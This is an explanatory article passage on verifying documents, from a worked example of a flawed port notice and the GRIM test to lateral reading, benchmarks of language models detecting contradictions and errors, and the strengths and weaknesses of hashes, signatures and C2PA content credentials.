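5. For each conflict, find the smallest change that would remove it, and ask whether a later revision, a typing error or some other innocent cause would explain that change.
6. Record which statements conflict, which agree, and which remain unchecked.

The list in the first step makes the agent look at more than it needs for its answer. With the port notice, it has to write down 37 and 412 as well as 11 per cent, and dividing 37 by 412 is then an obvious next step. Comparing the summary with the tables would have caught the error in the bixonimania trial, where fifty participants became fifty in each group.

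Code gives the same result every time, and a reader can rerun it, but the model still has to identify which numbers belong together. It can fail to recognise that 11 per cent is meant to be 37 divided by 412, even if the arithmetic is perfect.

### The dates and percentage in the port notice

For the port notice, a few lines of Python are enough:

```python
from datetime import date

date(2025, 3, 14).strftime("%A")                       # Friday
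100 * 37 / 412                                         # 8.98...
[n for n in range(413) if round(100 * n / 412) == 11]  # 44, 45, 46, 47
```

The heading gives the day as a Tuesday. The year could be wrong, since 14 March was a Tuesday in 2023, but the inspections of June 2025 would then fall even longer after the notice's date. Or the office may have published the notice in March and revised it in the summer without changing the heading, which would explain the inspections but not the weekday.

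Changing "March" to "October" would fix both problems, because 14 October 2025 was a Tuesday and came after the inspections. A clerk who reused an old notice could easily have forgotten to update the month.

This explanation is weaker than it looks. Of the six wrong weekdays the heading could have carried, four (Monday, Tuesday, Thursday and Sunday) match the 14th of at least one month between July and December 2025. A forger who picked a wrong weekday at random would therefore have had a two-in-three chance of picking one that a different month would explain equally well. A revision note or an archived copy of the page would be much better evidence.

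The percentage also has more than one possible repair. The last line of code shows that 44 to 47 failures among 412 containers would round to 11 per cent. If the only mistake is one wrong digit in the counts, the number of failures must be 47, mistyped as 37. Or both counts may be right and the percentage may refer to a smaller total. Thirty-seven is 11 per cent, after rounding, of any total from 322 to 352, so the office would get that result if it left out 60 to 90 containers, perhaps because inspectors never opened them.

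The agent could look for evidence of each of these explanations. If there was a typing error, the inspection log should show 47 failures. If the office used a smaller total, it should have a note about which containers it excluded. The notice contains neither the log nor such a note, so an agent that silently replaces 11 per cent with 9.0 has chosen one of several possible corrections without evidence.

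### Testing an average without the data

Many documents report an average without the numbers behind it. *The GRIM Test* (Brown and Heathers, 2017) describes a way to check some of these averages. GRIM stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means", and the test relies on the fact that a given number of whole numbers can produce only certain averages.

Suppose a paper reports a survey in which 28 people each gave a whole-number rating, and the mean rating was 5.19. The ratings must add up to a whole number. Multiplying 5.19 by 28 gives 145.32, so the nearest possible totals are 145 and 146. But 145/28 rounds to 5.18, and 146/28 rounds to 5.21. No set of 28 whole-number ratings has a mean that rounds to 5.19, so at least one of the reported numbers is wrong or incomplete.

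In general, a mean *m* printed to two decimal places is possible for *n* whole-number answers only if there is a whole number *T* for which

|*T*/*n* − *m*| ≤ 0.005.

The possible means are 1/*n* apart, so the test works best on small samples. With 28 answers, only 28 of the hundred endings from .00 to .99 can occur, and the test would catch about 72 per cent of wrong means if their endings were random. With 90 answers, it would catch about 10 per cent. With 100 or more, every two-decimal mean is possible, so the test can't detect any errors.

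The test doesn't apply to quantities such as weights and times, which need not be whole numbers, or to means that researchers have weighted or adjusted. Averages over several questions are also harder to test. If each of the 28 people answered four questions and the paper reports the mean of all 112 answers, the possible means are too close together for the test to rule out any value reported to two decimal places.

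An agent also has to know how many people answered. If one of the 28 skipped the question, a mean of 5.19 is possible after all, because 140/27 is 5.185. Rounding can also cause false alarms. Sixteen answers that add up to 114 have a mean of exactly 7.125, which most people would round to 7.13 but Python rounds to 7.12, so a careful program accepts both. The test covers only means, but as Allard explains, Jordan Anaya later developed a related check for standard deviations, which measure how widely the answers are spread.

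A percentage of people or objects is also a mean, with each one counted as 1 or 0. If the port notice had left out the number of failures and printed "11.0 per cent" of 412 containers, GRIM would have detected the error, because 45 failures make 10.9 per cent and 46 make 11.2. The less precise "11 per cent" would have passed the test.

Brown and Heathers examined 260 recent articles from leading psychology journals. They could apply the GRIM test to only 71, but 36 of those appeared to contain at least one impossible mean, and 16 contained more than one. When errors are this common, most are more likely to be reporting mistakes than fraud. A failed GRIM test is therefore a good reason to ask for the data, but not enough on its own to accuse anyone.

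### Careful forgeries and honest mistakes

These checks all detect carelessness, which isn't the same as dishonesty. Langlois and Seignobos wrote that most forgers had given themselves away through ignorance of how people wrote at the time, but historians can only count the forgers they have caught. Whoever forged the Donation could do little to check fourth-century usage. A forger today can run all of these checks on a draft, and a corrected port notice would pass them.

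Genuine documents sometimes fail these checks too, so a reader can be too suspicious. Langlois and Seignobos called extreme distrust "almost as mischievous as the extreme of credulity". They mention the French Jesuit Jean Hardouin, who attributed the works of Virgil and Horace to medieval monks, and scholars who condemned the genuine papal bull *Unam Sanctam* as a forgery. How much a flaw should lower trust depends partly on how often it appears in genuine documents of the same type.

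### Reading about the source elsewhere

A reader who can't settle the matter from the page can look up what others have written about its source. This is called lateral reading because people who do it open new browser tabs beside the original one.

The term comes from *Lateral Reading* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2017). The researchers watched 45 people judge websites on live internet connections. Ten were historians with doctorates, ten were professional fact checkers and 25 were first-year students at Stanford University. The participants thought aloud while the researchers recorded their screens. They could search wherever they liked but had a limit of a few minutes per task.

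In one task, participants compared articles about bullying from two American medical organisations. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the profession's main body and has 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians broke away from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples and has an estimated 200 to 500 members. The College's website has an official-looking logo, and its article had an abstract, a doctor's name and a list of references.

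All ten fact checkers judged the Academy more reliable. Five historians would not choose between the two, and 60 per cent of the students preferred the College. Seven historians commented on the College's references, generally as a reason to trust it, although four of the ten references led to an online dictionary, two news blogs and a legal advocacy group.

The fact checkers spent an average of 32 seconds on the College's first page before leaving it. One left after eight seconds and read about the organisation on Wikipedia, which led him to newspaper and campaign group reports. When he came back to the article, he noticed its advice that schools should not single out any group of pupils. He took this as a coded reference to pupils who are more likely to face bullying, such as gay pupils, and said he would have missed it if he had read only the article.

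In another task, participants judged a website that argued against raising the minimum wage. Its "About" page names a nonpartisan research institute, but a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels created the institute. Every fact checker discovered the firm's role, compared with six historians and 40 per cent of students. Participants also had to find out who had paid for a lawsuit over teachers' job security in California.

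| What the participants assessed | Maximum score | Fact checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The College's website | 2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| The Academy's website | 2 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Minimum wage website (before a hint) | 4 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Who paid for the lawsuit | 4 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

The students found the lawsuit's backer fastest, in 1 minute 42 seconds on average, but often took his name from a partisan site without checking another source. The fact checkers took 26 seconds longer because they read through the search results before opening any, and then confirmed the name in a second source. One historian spent nearly three minutes on the original court document, which did not mention the backer.

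Historians did badly at source criticism, perhaps because most of them work with printed documents in archives, where a catalogue usually tells them where a document came from. On the web, they read the page closely, as if they already knew its origin, but the bullying article had no obvious contradiction for them to find. The fact checkers started with external criticism, by asking who had made the page.

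The tasks suited the fact checkers' approach. The minimum wage site concealed its sponsor, so nobody could earn full marks without leaving the site. The groups were small, and two of the ten historians read much as the fact checkers did. None of the reported tasks depended on finding a wrong date or sum, so the results don't show that lateral reading can replace checks on the document itself.

An agent can read laterally by searching for the publisher instead of the topic, but the wording of the search matters. One historian searched for the name of the minimum wage site without quotation marks or any question about its funding, and got a full page of results from the organisation she was investigating. An agent can avoid this by excluding the publisher's own site. It must also judge the pages it finds, since some may repeat what the publisher wrote about itself.

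A search for the Office of Port Statistics would find the notice and the *Harbour Review* article, but no law establishing the office, no staff and no earlier notices. Langlois and Seignobos treated this kind of absence as evidence. They were suspicious of a charter supposedly from the time of the Merovingians, the early Frankish kings, if nobody had quoted it before the seventeenth century. Missing records would be weaker evidence against a small foreign office whose records might be offline or in another language. If the port office were real, the search would find plenty of reassuring pages about it, but the agent would still have to divide 37 by 412 to discover that the percentage was wrong.

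## How well language models find contradictions when asked to look

The agents in the earlier experiments were mostly answering ordinary questions, and nobody had asked them to examine the documents they found. Researchers have also tested an easier case, giving a model one document and telling it to search for flaws. The results show how much an agent could notice if it looked, though agents sometimes accept falsehoods they can detect.

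Li, Raheja and Kumar (2023) built an early benchmark, *CONTRADOC*, by planting one contradiction in each of 449 news articles, stories and Wikipedia passages and adding 442 documents without one. GPT-4 did best of the four models they tested, but they still found it unreliable, especially on contradictions that depended on nuance or context.

### Quoting the right sentence

A model can correctly answer that a document contradicts itself and still have the wrong sentence in mind. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, therefore score the sentences that a model quotes as evidence. If *E* is the set of sentences at fault and *Q* is the set the model quotes, they calculate:

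- hit = 1 if *Q* contains all of *E*, and 0 otherwise
- precision = |*E* ∩ *Q*| / |*Q*|
- recall = |*E* ∩ *Q*| / |*E*|

Suppose an annotator marks four statements in the port notice as faulty: the weekday, the June inspections, the percentage and the hash. A model quotes the weekday, the percentage and the reference to the *Harbour Review*. Its precision is 2/3, its recall is 1/2, and it doesn't score a hit.

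The table gives GPT-4o's results on the ContraDoc documents with four methods.

| Method | Contradictory documents flagged (%) | Sound documents flagged (%) | Planted sentence quoted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask once | 76.3 | 39.9 | 53.6 |
| Ask several times and take the majority verdict | 78.7 | 29.7 | 55.6 |
| Ask, then have the model review its answer | 67.0 | 14.4 | 49.0 |
| Delete the quoted sentences, ask again, then filter the results | 76.3 | 39.9 | 57.1 |

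When asked once, GPT-4o gave the right verdict for 76.3 per cent of the contradictory documents, but gave both the right verdict and the right evidence for only 53.6 per cent. Asking it to review its answer removed almost two-thirds of the false alarms but lowered its detection rate by about nine percentage points. The same instruction lowered the detection rate of a weaker model, Llama 3.2 90B, from 61.6 to 26.7 per cent.

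Tan and colleagues also joined pairs of contradictory documents into longer ones, each with two planted sentences. Even with several attempts per document, GPT-4o quoted both sentences in only 4.6 per cent of cases. Its average recall was 39.3 per cent, so it found exactly one of the two in about 69 per cent of cases. If it had found each sentence independently, it would have found both about 15 per cent of the time. It seems to have stopped after the first, perhaps because the prompt asked for sentences that contradict each other and one conflict was enough to satisfy that request. An agent that notices the wrong weekday in the port notice could likewise stop before it checks the percentage.

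One remedy for this is to delete the sentences the model quoted and ask again, repeating until it reports nothing more. On the original documents, this raised the share of planted sentences found from 53.6 to 63.4 per cent, but the model then quoted six sentences per document instead of two. The filter in the table's last row brought that number back down to about two, but lost some of the gain in planted sentences found.

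### Catching more or being right more often

In *LegalWiz*, Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues (2025) measured the trade-off between catching contradictions and avoiding false flags. They generated 50 legal documents for an invented aerospace company and planted contradictions in them, such as two different start dates for the same rule. They then compared three detectors on 100 pairs of sentences, each pair from a single document: a small language model trained to classify whether one sentence contradicts another, GPT-4o, and a combination of the two. Recall is the share of real contradictions that a detector flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are right. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

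| Detector | Contradictions caught (of 38) | False flags (of 62 other pairs) | Recall (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 31 | 52 | 81.6 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4o | 29 | 10 | 76.3 | 74.4 |
| Both combined | 34 | 4 | 89.5 | 89.5 |

The small model catches two more contradictions than GPT-4o but raises 42 more false flags. That may be acceptable if a quick check, such as a line of code, can test each flag, but it is too many if each flag makes an agent run a new search or shows the user a warning.

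The combined detector avoids much of the trade-off. When its two parts disagree, it uses the result from the more confident one. It still makes mistakes. For example, it flagged a contradiction in a document where summaries go to the opposing lawyers automatically on submission, but two people must approve them before submission. Both rules can hold because approval comes first.

These scores are higher than a model would get by reading freely, because someone had already put the two sentences side by side. The scores also leave out accidental contradictions that every detector missed, because the pool contained only planted pairs and pairs that at least one detector had flagged. The combined detector's precision fell to 66.1 per cent when it compared sentences from different documents. People who read the full documents noticed a contradiction in only 43 per cent of cases.

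### Errors in scientific papers

Scientific papers are longer and more technical, and many of their errors are faults of reasoning rather than plain contradictions. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) planted 713 errors in papers accepted at a 2025 machine learning conference. They had GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro extract a paper's main claims, then rewrite a passage to undermine one of them without disturbing the surrounding text. Five models then read the altered papers, and each could list up to ten suspect passages in order of importance.

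GPT-5 did best, listing the planted error in 39.1 per cent of papers, though the error was among its first three guesses in 19.2 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last, listing the error in 19.8 per cent of papers. Part of the gap arises because GPT-5 typically listed nine passages and Gemini four. GPT-5's first guess was correct in 9.0 per cent of papers, compared with 6.6 per cent for Gemini.

The low scores also reflect how the researchers chose the errors. They first discarded those that seemed too easy. Then they gave each altered paper to a fresh copy of the model that had planted the error and told it that a claim had been broken. GPT-5 found 726 of the 1,358 remaining errors it had planted, and the researchers discarded those too. The benchmark therefore measures performance on errors that one strong model had already missed.

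In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) looked for errors already present in 2,500 published AI papers. They used one GPT-5 call to list objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and mismatches between text and tables, and a second to remove doubtful ones. This checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2 per cent of papers. The average for NeurIPS papers rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025.

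The researchers examined 316 of these flags by hand and confirmed 263 (83.2 per cent) as real mistakes, most of them minor. One paper, for instance, gives 500 optimisation steps in the text and 1,000 in a table. The 316 flags came from 60 papers in which the checker had reported something potentially serious, so its precision could differ in other papers. To estimate how much the checker missed, the researchers planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and it found 60 per cent of them.

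*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result on real errors. The test used 26 mathematics and computer science papers containing 29 equation or proof errors that had led to corrections or retractions. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the errors (55.2 per cent). The Paper Assistant Tool, which runs the same model many times, found 26 (89.7 per cent).

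The tool first divides a paper into groups of related pages and gives the difficult groups more computing time. Separate agents then check each group, with the whole paper available for reference, and a final agent merges their reports. In a mathematics paper on Banach spaces, the single call accepted a false statement, while the tool constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

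Some of the tool's advantage could come from retraction notices, which are often online. Its final agent can use Google Search to check whether the papers and theorems mentioned in the reports exist, and a notice found this way would reveal the error without the tool having to detect it. Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, turned off web search in a similar test for this reason.

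### Planted errors and natural ones

Scoring is fairly simple when researchers plant the errors, because they know what is wrong and where. But a planted error can also stand out from the text around it. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had a language model insert 1,164 contradictions into conference papers and asked people to judge 50 of them. The judges said that 34 per cent of these did not fit coherently with the surrounding sentences, which could give a model a clue unrelated to the contradiction.

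The same study tested a reviewing system built on Claude Sonnet 4 on both planted and real errors. The system caught more than 70 per cent of the planted contradictions that affected a paper's main claim. A contradiction counted as caught if any of four reviews mentioned it. In papers that their authors had withdrawn because of a real error, the system found the error 16 per cent of the time if the match had to be exact, and 26 per cent if a similar complaint counted.

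Not all of this drop is due to planted errors being easier to find. The system was designed for machine learning papers, but most of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics and physics. Descriptions of natural errors are also often vague. One author's withdrawal comment mentioned only "a flaw in Lemma 9". The system's review had criticised the proof of Lemma 9, but the model that scored the answers did not accept this as an exact match.

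Zhang and Abernethy built this collection of withdrawn papers from 6,018 whose authors reported critical errors, keeping the 1,225 with a clear description of an error that a reader could find in the manuscript. Given up to five guesses per paper, OpenAI's o3 identified the author's stated error in 48.2 per cent of a 245-paper test set. For a paper to count, two judging models had to agree that o3 had found the error. The more lenient judge alone would have given o3 80.4 per cent, and the stricter one 50.2 per cent.

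A paper with one known error may contain others that nobody has described. A model that finds one of those gets no credit and may appear to have raised a false alarm. Withdrawn papers also over-represent errors that someone noticed and that were serious enough for an author to act on.

The port notice resembles the planted kind, but it is much shorter than a paper and far easier to check, so scores on mathematical proofs probably understate how well a model would do on it. The models in these studies are also older than the best available in late 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest of them, scored 55.2 per cent with a single call, while the best score in the original study of the same errors was 21.1 per cent. This suggests that results have improved quickly, although the original study's stricter marking accounts for part of the difference.

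### Long documents and distant passages

Models find the same contradiction more easily in a short extract than in a full paper. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested models on papers about microbes and cancer in which a human reader had found 13 contradictions. The models missed most of these in the full texts. When shown the contradictions in isolation, GPT-5 caught 12, Gemini 2.5 Flash 11 and the small GPT-5 Nano 9. The paper attributes the earlier failures to the limited amount of text a model can handle at once. But isolating a contradiction also shows the model where to look, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of the hint.

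Length can matter even when the whole document fits in the model's input. Jayaram and colleagues point out that checking a hard proof takes so much written reasoning that the model can run out of space before it reaches the other sections. While building their system, Teo and colleagues noticed that models understood papers less well as the input grew longer.

There is less direct evidence on how the distance between two conflicting passages affects detection. Tan and colleagues cite psychological research in which people struggled to notice contradictions that were far apart in long, unfamiliar texts. Models can sometimes catch such contradictions, since the two step counts that Bianchi and colleagues' checker compared were five pages apart. Teo and colleagues found that models detected altered statements less often when more logical steps separated them from the paper's main claim. They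 call this separation "distance", but their result shows that models more often miss errors in minor details, wherever those details appear.

In the port notice, the counts and the percentage are close together. In a 40-page report, the counts might be in an appendix, far from the percentage. The procedure described earlier would put both in one list of figures, which the agent could search for conflicts without rereading the report.

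### False alarms

A model can detect every flawed document by calling every document flawed, and some models come close to doing this. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three models with downloadable weights on about 34,000 articles from eight journals. Thelwall asked the models whether each article contained "clear errors" in its research methods and told them to leave out any errors they were unsure about. Google's Gemma 3 27B reported clear errors in 97 to 100 per cent of the articles in each journal.

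The rate for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B ranged from 58 per cent in a humanities journal to 95 per cent in one on sustainability. The article says the model exceeded 90 per cent in six journals, but the counts in its table give only five, with the sixth at 89.0 per cent. The rate depended more on the model than on the journal. In the humanities journal, Gemma's rate was 39 percentage points higher than GPT-OSS's for the same articles, so the two models must have disagreed about at least 39 per cent of them.

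Thelwall informally checked claims about 30 articles. Some were wrong, some were right but trivial (such as a missing decimal point), and only two seemed to be plausible cases of a more serious error.

These rates are similar to the 99.2 per cent of papers that Bianchi and colleagues' checker flagged, but most of that checker's flags were correct. Published articles often contain errors. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) notes that statcheck, a program that recalculates statistical results from the numbers printed beside them, found at least one inconsistency in about half of the psychology papers examined. The share of published articles that a model flags is therefore not its false-alarm rate. Measuring that rate requires documents known to be sound, or a person to check each flag.

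The false-alarm rate matters most when flaws are rare. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 official notices, of which 50 contradict themselves, and performs as GPT-4o did when asked once. It flags 38 of the contradictory notices but also 379 of the 950 sound ones, so only about 9 per cent of its flags are right. If it reviews its answers first, it flags about 34 of the contradictory notices and 137 of the sound ones, and about 20 per cent of its flags are right.

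Repeated searching makes the problem worse unless something filters the results. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that lists ten possible problems per reading and has a 10 per cent chance of including a critical error. Ten readings produce about 100 items for a person to check. If the readings are independent, there is still a 35 per cent chance that none of them includes the critical error (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

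Some false alarms come from the software that prepares the document. In one paper that Bianchi and colleagues examined, the conversion from PDF to text dropped a square root sign, and the checker reported the resulting formula as a mistake. The checker also flagged a correctly defined symbol because other papers usually use a different letter. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal*, GPT-5 Nano reported nonexistent inconsistencies in sample sizes and in the counts of a four-cell table. An agent can catch many of these false alarms by checking the original page and repeating the calculation before it reports a flaw.

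Dates need particular care. Authors who used the Paper Assistant Tool before submitting to two conferences often complained that it reported date problems that didn't exist and that its knowledge was outdated. A model whose training data ended in 2024 might call any mention of June 2025 impossible because it treats that month as the future. It would then flag the port notice's inspections for the wrong reason, and would also flag those in a July notice that had no contradiction.

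## Checking hashes, signatures and content credentials

The "SHA-256" line in the port notice can make the document look verified, but a hash helps only a reader who has a file to compare it with.

### What a hash proves

The *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets the rules for computing a SHA-256 hash. SHA-256 turns a file of almost any length into 256 bits. The hash takes 64 hexadecimal digits (0–9 or a–f) to write out, because each digit stands for four bits. NIST considers it infeasible to construct a file that produces a given hash, or to find two different files with the same hash.

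A matching hash shows that a reader's file is identical to the one hashed earlier. It doesn't show who wrote the file or whether its contents are true, and anyone can hash a false document.

An agent can check a hash in five steps:

1. Check that the string is well formed. A SHA-256 hash in the usual notation has exactly 64 characters, all of them digits or letters from a to f.
2. Identify the file that the hash belongs to, and download it in its original form.
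3. Compute the file's hash with code.
4. Compare the two strings in full, also with code.
5. Find out whether the published hash came by a route independent of the file.

An agent can easily get the second step wrong because the software around the model usually converts web pages and PDFs to plain text. The hash of the converted text won't match the hash of the original file.

The fifth step matters because someone who can replace a file can often replace the hash beside it. In February 2016, attackers broke into the website of the Linux Mint operating system and pointed its download links to a version containing malware. CNCF's *Hacked Linux Mint* reports that hundreds of people downloaded it. The project told users to check their copies against hashes on its website, but Lee pointed out in *Backdoored Linux Mint, and the Perils of Checksums* that an attacker who can change a link can change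 the hash too.

Those hashes used MD5, an older and weaker algorithm. Lee wrote that an attacker could easily build a malicious file with the same MD5 hash as the genuine one, which overstates the weakness. The known practical attacks let someone create two files that share a hash, but not a file that matches one somebody else has already published. An MD5 match still doesn't rule out a dishonest publisher preparing a true and a false version together and swapping them later.

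| Outcome | What the agent can report | What it cannot conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Match | The file is the same as the one that someone hashed | That the contents are true, or, if the hash and file came from the same place, that nobody replaced both |
| Mismatch | The file differs from the one that someone hashed, or the printed hash is wrong | That someone tampered with the file |
| Cannot be checked | No comparison was possible, and the reason | That the file is genuine or that it is false |

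A hash mismatch often has an innocent cause. The publisher may have corrected the file without updating the hash, or hashed a compressed archive instead of the file inside it.

### The hash in the port notice

The string in the port notice fails the first step because it is two characters short. Someone may have lost two characters while copying it, or a badly written program may have dropped leading zeros, although only about one hash in 273 begins with exactly two zeros.

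If the office supplied the file, the agent could test these explanations by computing the full hash and checking whether removing two characters gives the printed string. A match on the other 62 characters could not plausibly be a coincidence. But the notice has no file attached and doesn't identify one. The hash can't be of the finished notice either, since adding the string would change the notice's hash.

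The result is therefore "cannot be checked", and the agent can report it in one sentence: "The notice prints a 62-character string as a SHA-256 hash, which should have 64 characters, and supplies no file to compare it with." Like a reference that nobody can look up, the string adds no support to the notice's claims.

A correct hash wouldn't support the figures either. Even if the notice came with a spreadsheet of inspections whose hash matched, 37 failures among 412 containers would still be 9.0 per cent. Someone who had invented the inspections could also have hashed the spreadsheet.

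### Why the agent has to run code

SHA-256 puts each 512-bit block of a file through 64 rounds of calculation, and a single error changes the whole result. A language model may remember the hash of a common word such as "hello" from its training data, but it can't work out the hash of a new file without a tool. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) included computing hashes as one of 15 types of single-step task in a benchmark of tool use. When they told the open model Qwen3-14B that tools were expensive and that it should use them sparingly, its accuracy across all 15 types fell by about 16 percentage points.

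Models are unreliable even at counting the characters in a string. They process text in chunks that often contain several characters, and *CharBench* (2025) reports poor results when models had to count or locate individual characters. Models can also miscount whole items. In one test in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), Qwen 32B answered 12 for 85 per cent of lists with 11 items. A model that expects a hash to have 64 characters might similarly fail to notice that two are missing.

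Copying is another possible source of error. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, found that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro often failed to reproduce long strings exactly. They chose repetitive strings on purpose, and accuracy fell as the repetition increased. Hashes are short and have little repetition, so models probably copy them more reliably. Still, a single wrong character would turn a match into a mismatch, so the code should read the string from the saved page:

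```python
import hashlib, re
from pathlib import Path

text = Path("notice.txt").read_text()
printed = re.search(r"SHA-256\W+(\w+)", text).group(1)

len(printed)                                     # 62
bool(re.fullmatch(r"[0-9a-fA-F]{64}", printed))  # False

# Possible only if the publisher supplies the file:
actual = hashlib.sha256(Path("inspections.csv").read_bytes()).hexdigest()
actual == printed.lower()
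```

### Signatures, timestamps and archived pages

Other kinds of evidence can link a file to a person or a date.

| Evidence | Question it answers | What the reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | Is this the same file? | The place that published the hash |
| Digital signature | Who signed this file? | That the key belongs to that signer, who has kept it secret |
| Trusted timestamp | By what date did this file exist? | The timestamping service |
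| Web archive capture | What did this page contain on that date? | The archive |

To sign a file, the signer's software combines the file's hash with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should have. Anyone with the matching public key can then check the signature. Checking signatures would have helped Linux Mint's users, because the attackers controlled the website but, according to CNCF, did not have the developers' keys. The project did sign its list of hashes, but Lee noted that the download page neither mentioned the signature nor explained how to check it. Users also need to get the public key from an independent source, or an attacker can supply a different one. Often a recognised company issues a certificate vouching that a key belongs to a particular organisation.

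To get a trusted timestamp, someone sends a file's hash to an outside service, which signs the hash together with the current time. The signature proves that the file existed by then, though the file may be much older. Suppose the port notice had a timestamp from March 2025. Someone must then have written that inspections were "completed in June 2025" before June began, so a later revision could not explain the date. A timestamp from August would fit either a revision or a forgery.

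Web archives such as the Wayback Machine save dated copies of pages. If a copy of the notice from late March leaves out the June inspections, the office probably added them later and forgot to change the heading. If the copy includes them, the contradiction was there from the start. Not finding a copy proves little, since archives miss many pages.

Anyone can ask the Wayback Machine to save a page, so an archived copy doesn't mean that the archive has vouched for its contents. An archived page can also combine text and images saved on different dates. If the notice loaded its figures from a separate file, the agent would need to check when the archive saved that file.

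### Content credentials

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard that combines several of these methods. A camera, editing program or AI image generator that follows the standard attaches a manifest, also called a content credential, to each file. The manifest contains statements about the file, such as when someone created it, which tools they used and whether AI was involved. It also contains a hash of the content, and the camera or program signs the manifest.

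A program called a validator later recomputes the hash, checks the signature and looks for the signer on a list of trusted ones. If all three checks pass, the manifest belongs to the file, nobody has altered it since signing, and the signature comes from a recognised signer. C2PA states explicitly that this does not establish whether the statements in the manifest are true, and Microsoft, one of its founders, agrees. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, write that trust in the content depends on how far the reader trusts the signer. If the port notice were a PDF with a valid credential from a real statistics office, a reader would know that the mistaken 11 per cent figure came from that office.

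A missing credential is very weak evidence of anything. Credentials are optional, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that taking a screenshot, re-encoding a file or uploading it to most platforms removes them. C2PA acknowledges that its design doesn't prevent someone from deleting the whole manifest. As a partial remedy, a publisher can keep a copy of the manifest online and put an invisible watermark in the image that software can use to find it.

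A missing credential is weak evidence that a photograph is fake when few genuine photographs carry one. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines a signal's durability as the probability that it survives the changes a file is likely to go through. Suppose that 20 per cent of genuine photographs start with a credential, that durability is 0.5, and that no fakes have credentials. Then 90 per cent of genuine photographs and all fakes reach the reader without one. If half of all photographs are fake, the chance that one without a credential is fake is 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 53 per cent, which is only three percentage points higher than the chance for any photograph.

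### Criticism of the C2PA standard

Even a valid credential may prove less than C2PA intends. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (April 2026), Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues tested the standard and several validators. The team includes researchers from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and the US National Security Agency. They found only two security claims in the specification: that validators can detect changes to the credentials, and that they can detect changes to certain parts of the file. They conclude that C2PA achieves neither.

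Validators may accept credentials from compromised signers. When someone steals or misuses a signing key, the issuer should revoke its certificate, but the specification doesn't require validators to check for revocation. A photographer used a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one validator still reported the signature as valid and another reported it as invalid, but neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

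Dates and places can also be wrong. The timestamp covers the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so an attacker can replace it without detection. The standard also lets software leave parts of a file unprotected, partly so that people can remove private information later. Google's Pixel 10 Pro stores a photograph's location in one of these unprotected parts. When Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location, a validator displayed the false one without a warning.

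Genuine files can also fail validation. An image from a pilot scheme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed it. The researchers attribute such failures partly to expired certificates.

Supporters of the standard answer some of these criticisms. C2PA runs a conformance programme that it says holds manufacturers accountable, and publishes a list of approved products. Golaszewski and colleagues object that certification relies largely on what companies report about their own products. On revocation, the Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes content credentials, presents as an advantage the fact that validators don't have to query an online service whenever someone views a file. This allows validation long after signing, and the critics accept that privacy was a reason for the design. But a validator that relies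 on a certificate's status at the time of signing can't take account of a theft discovered later.

Young and colleagues defend the approach but accept that many current uses are weak. They say an ordinary camera without an internet connection can't provide high-confidence results, and they recommend secure hardware for signing. They also want public validators to display only high-confidence results and to use watermarks to recover lost manifests.

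The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how far people can rely on credentials now. Golaszewski and colleagues call C2PA promising but advise against using it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. They report that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification include some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of their concerns. For now, an agent could run two validators, check for revocation separately and report any disagreement.

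### Valid credentials that contradict a watermark

A signer can also mislead people without breaking any of the cryptography. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (March 2026), Nemecek, He and colleagues generated 500 images with AI and put an invisible watermark in each to identify it as synthetic. They then signed two copies of every image. One copy's manifest listed an AI model as the image's creator. The other's listed only an edit in a photo editor and left out the field for the image's origin.

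Both sets of credentials passed the cryptographic checks. The researchers submitted one image to Content Credentials Verify, a public validator, which labelled it as AI-generated with the honest manifest and as human-edited with the misleading one. The validator did not check for the watermark. It displayed a warning that the signer was unrecognised, because the researchers had made their own certificate, but they expect a commercially trusted certificate would remove this warning.

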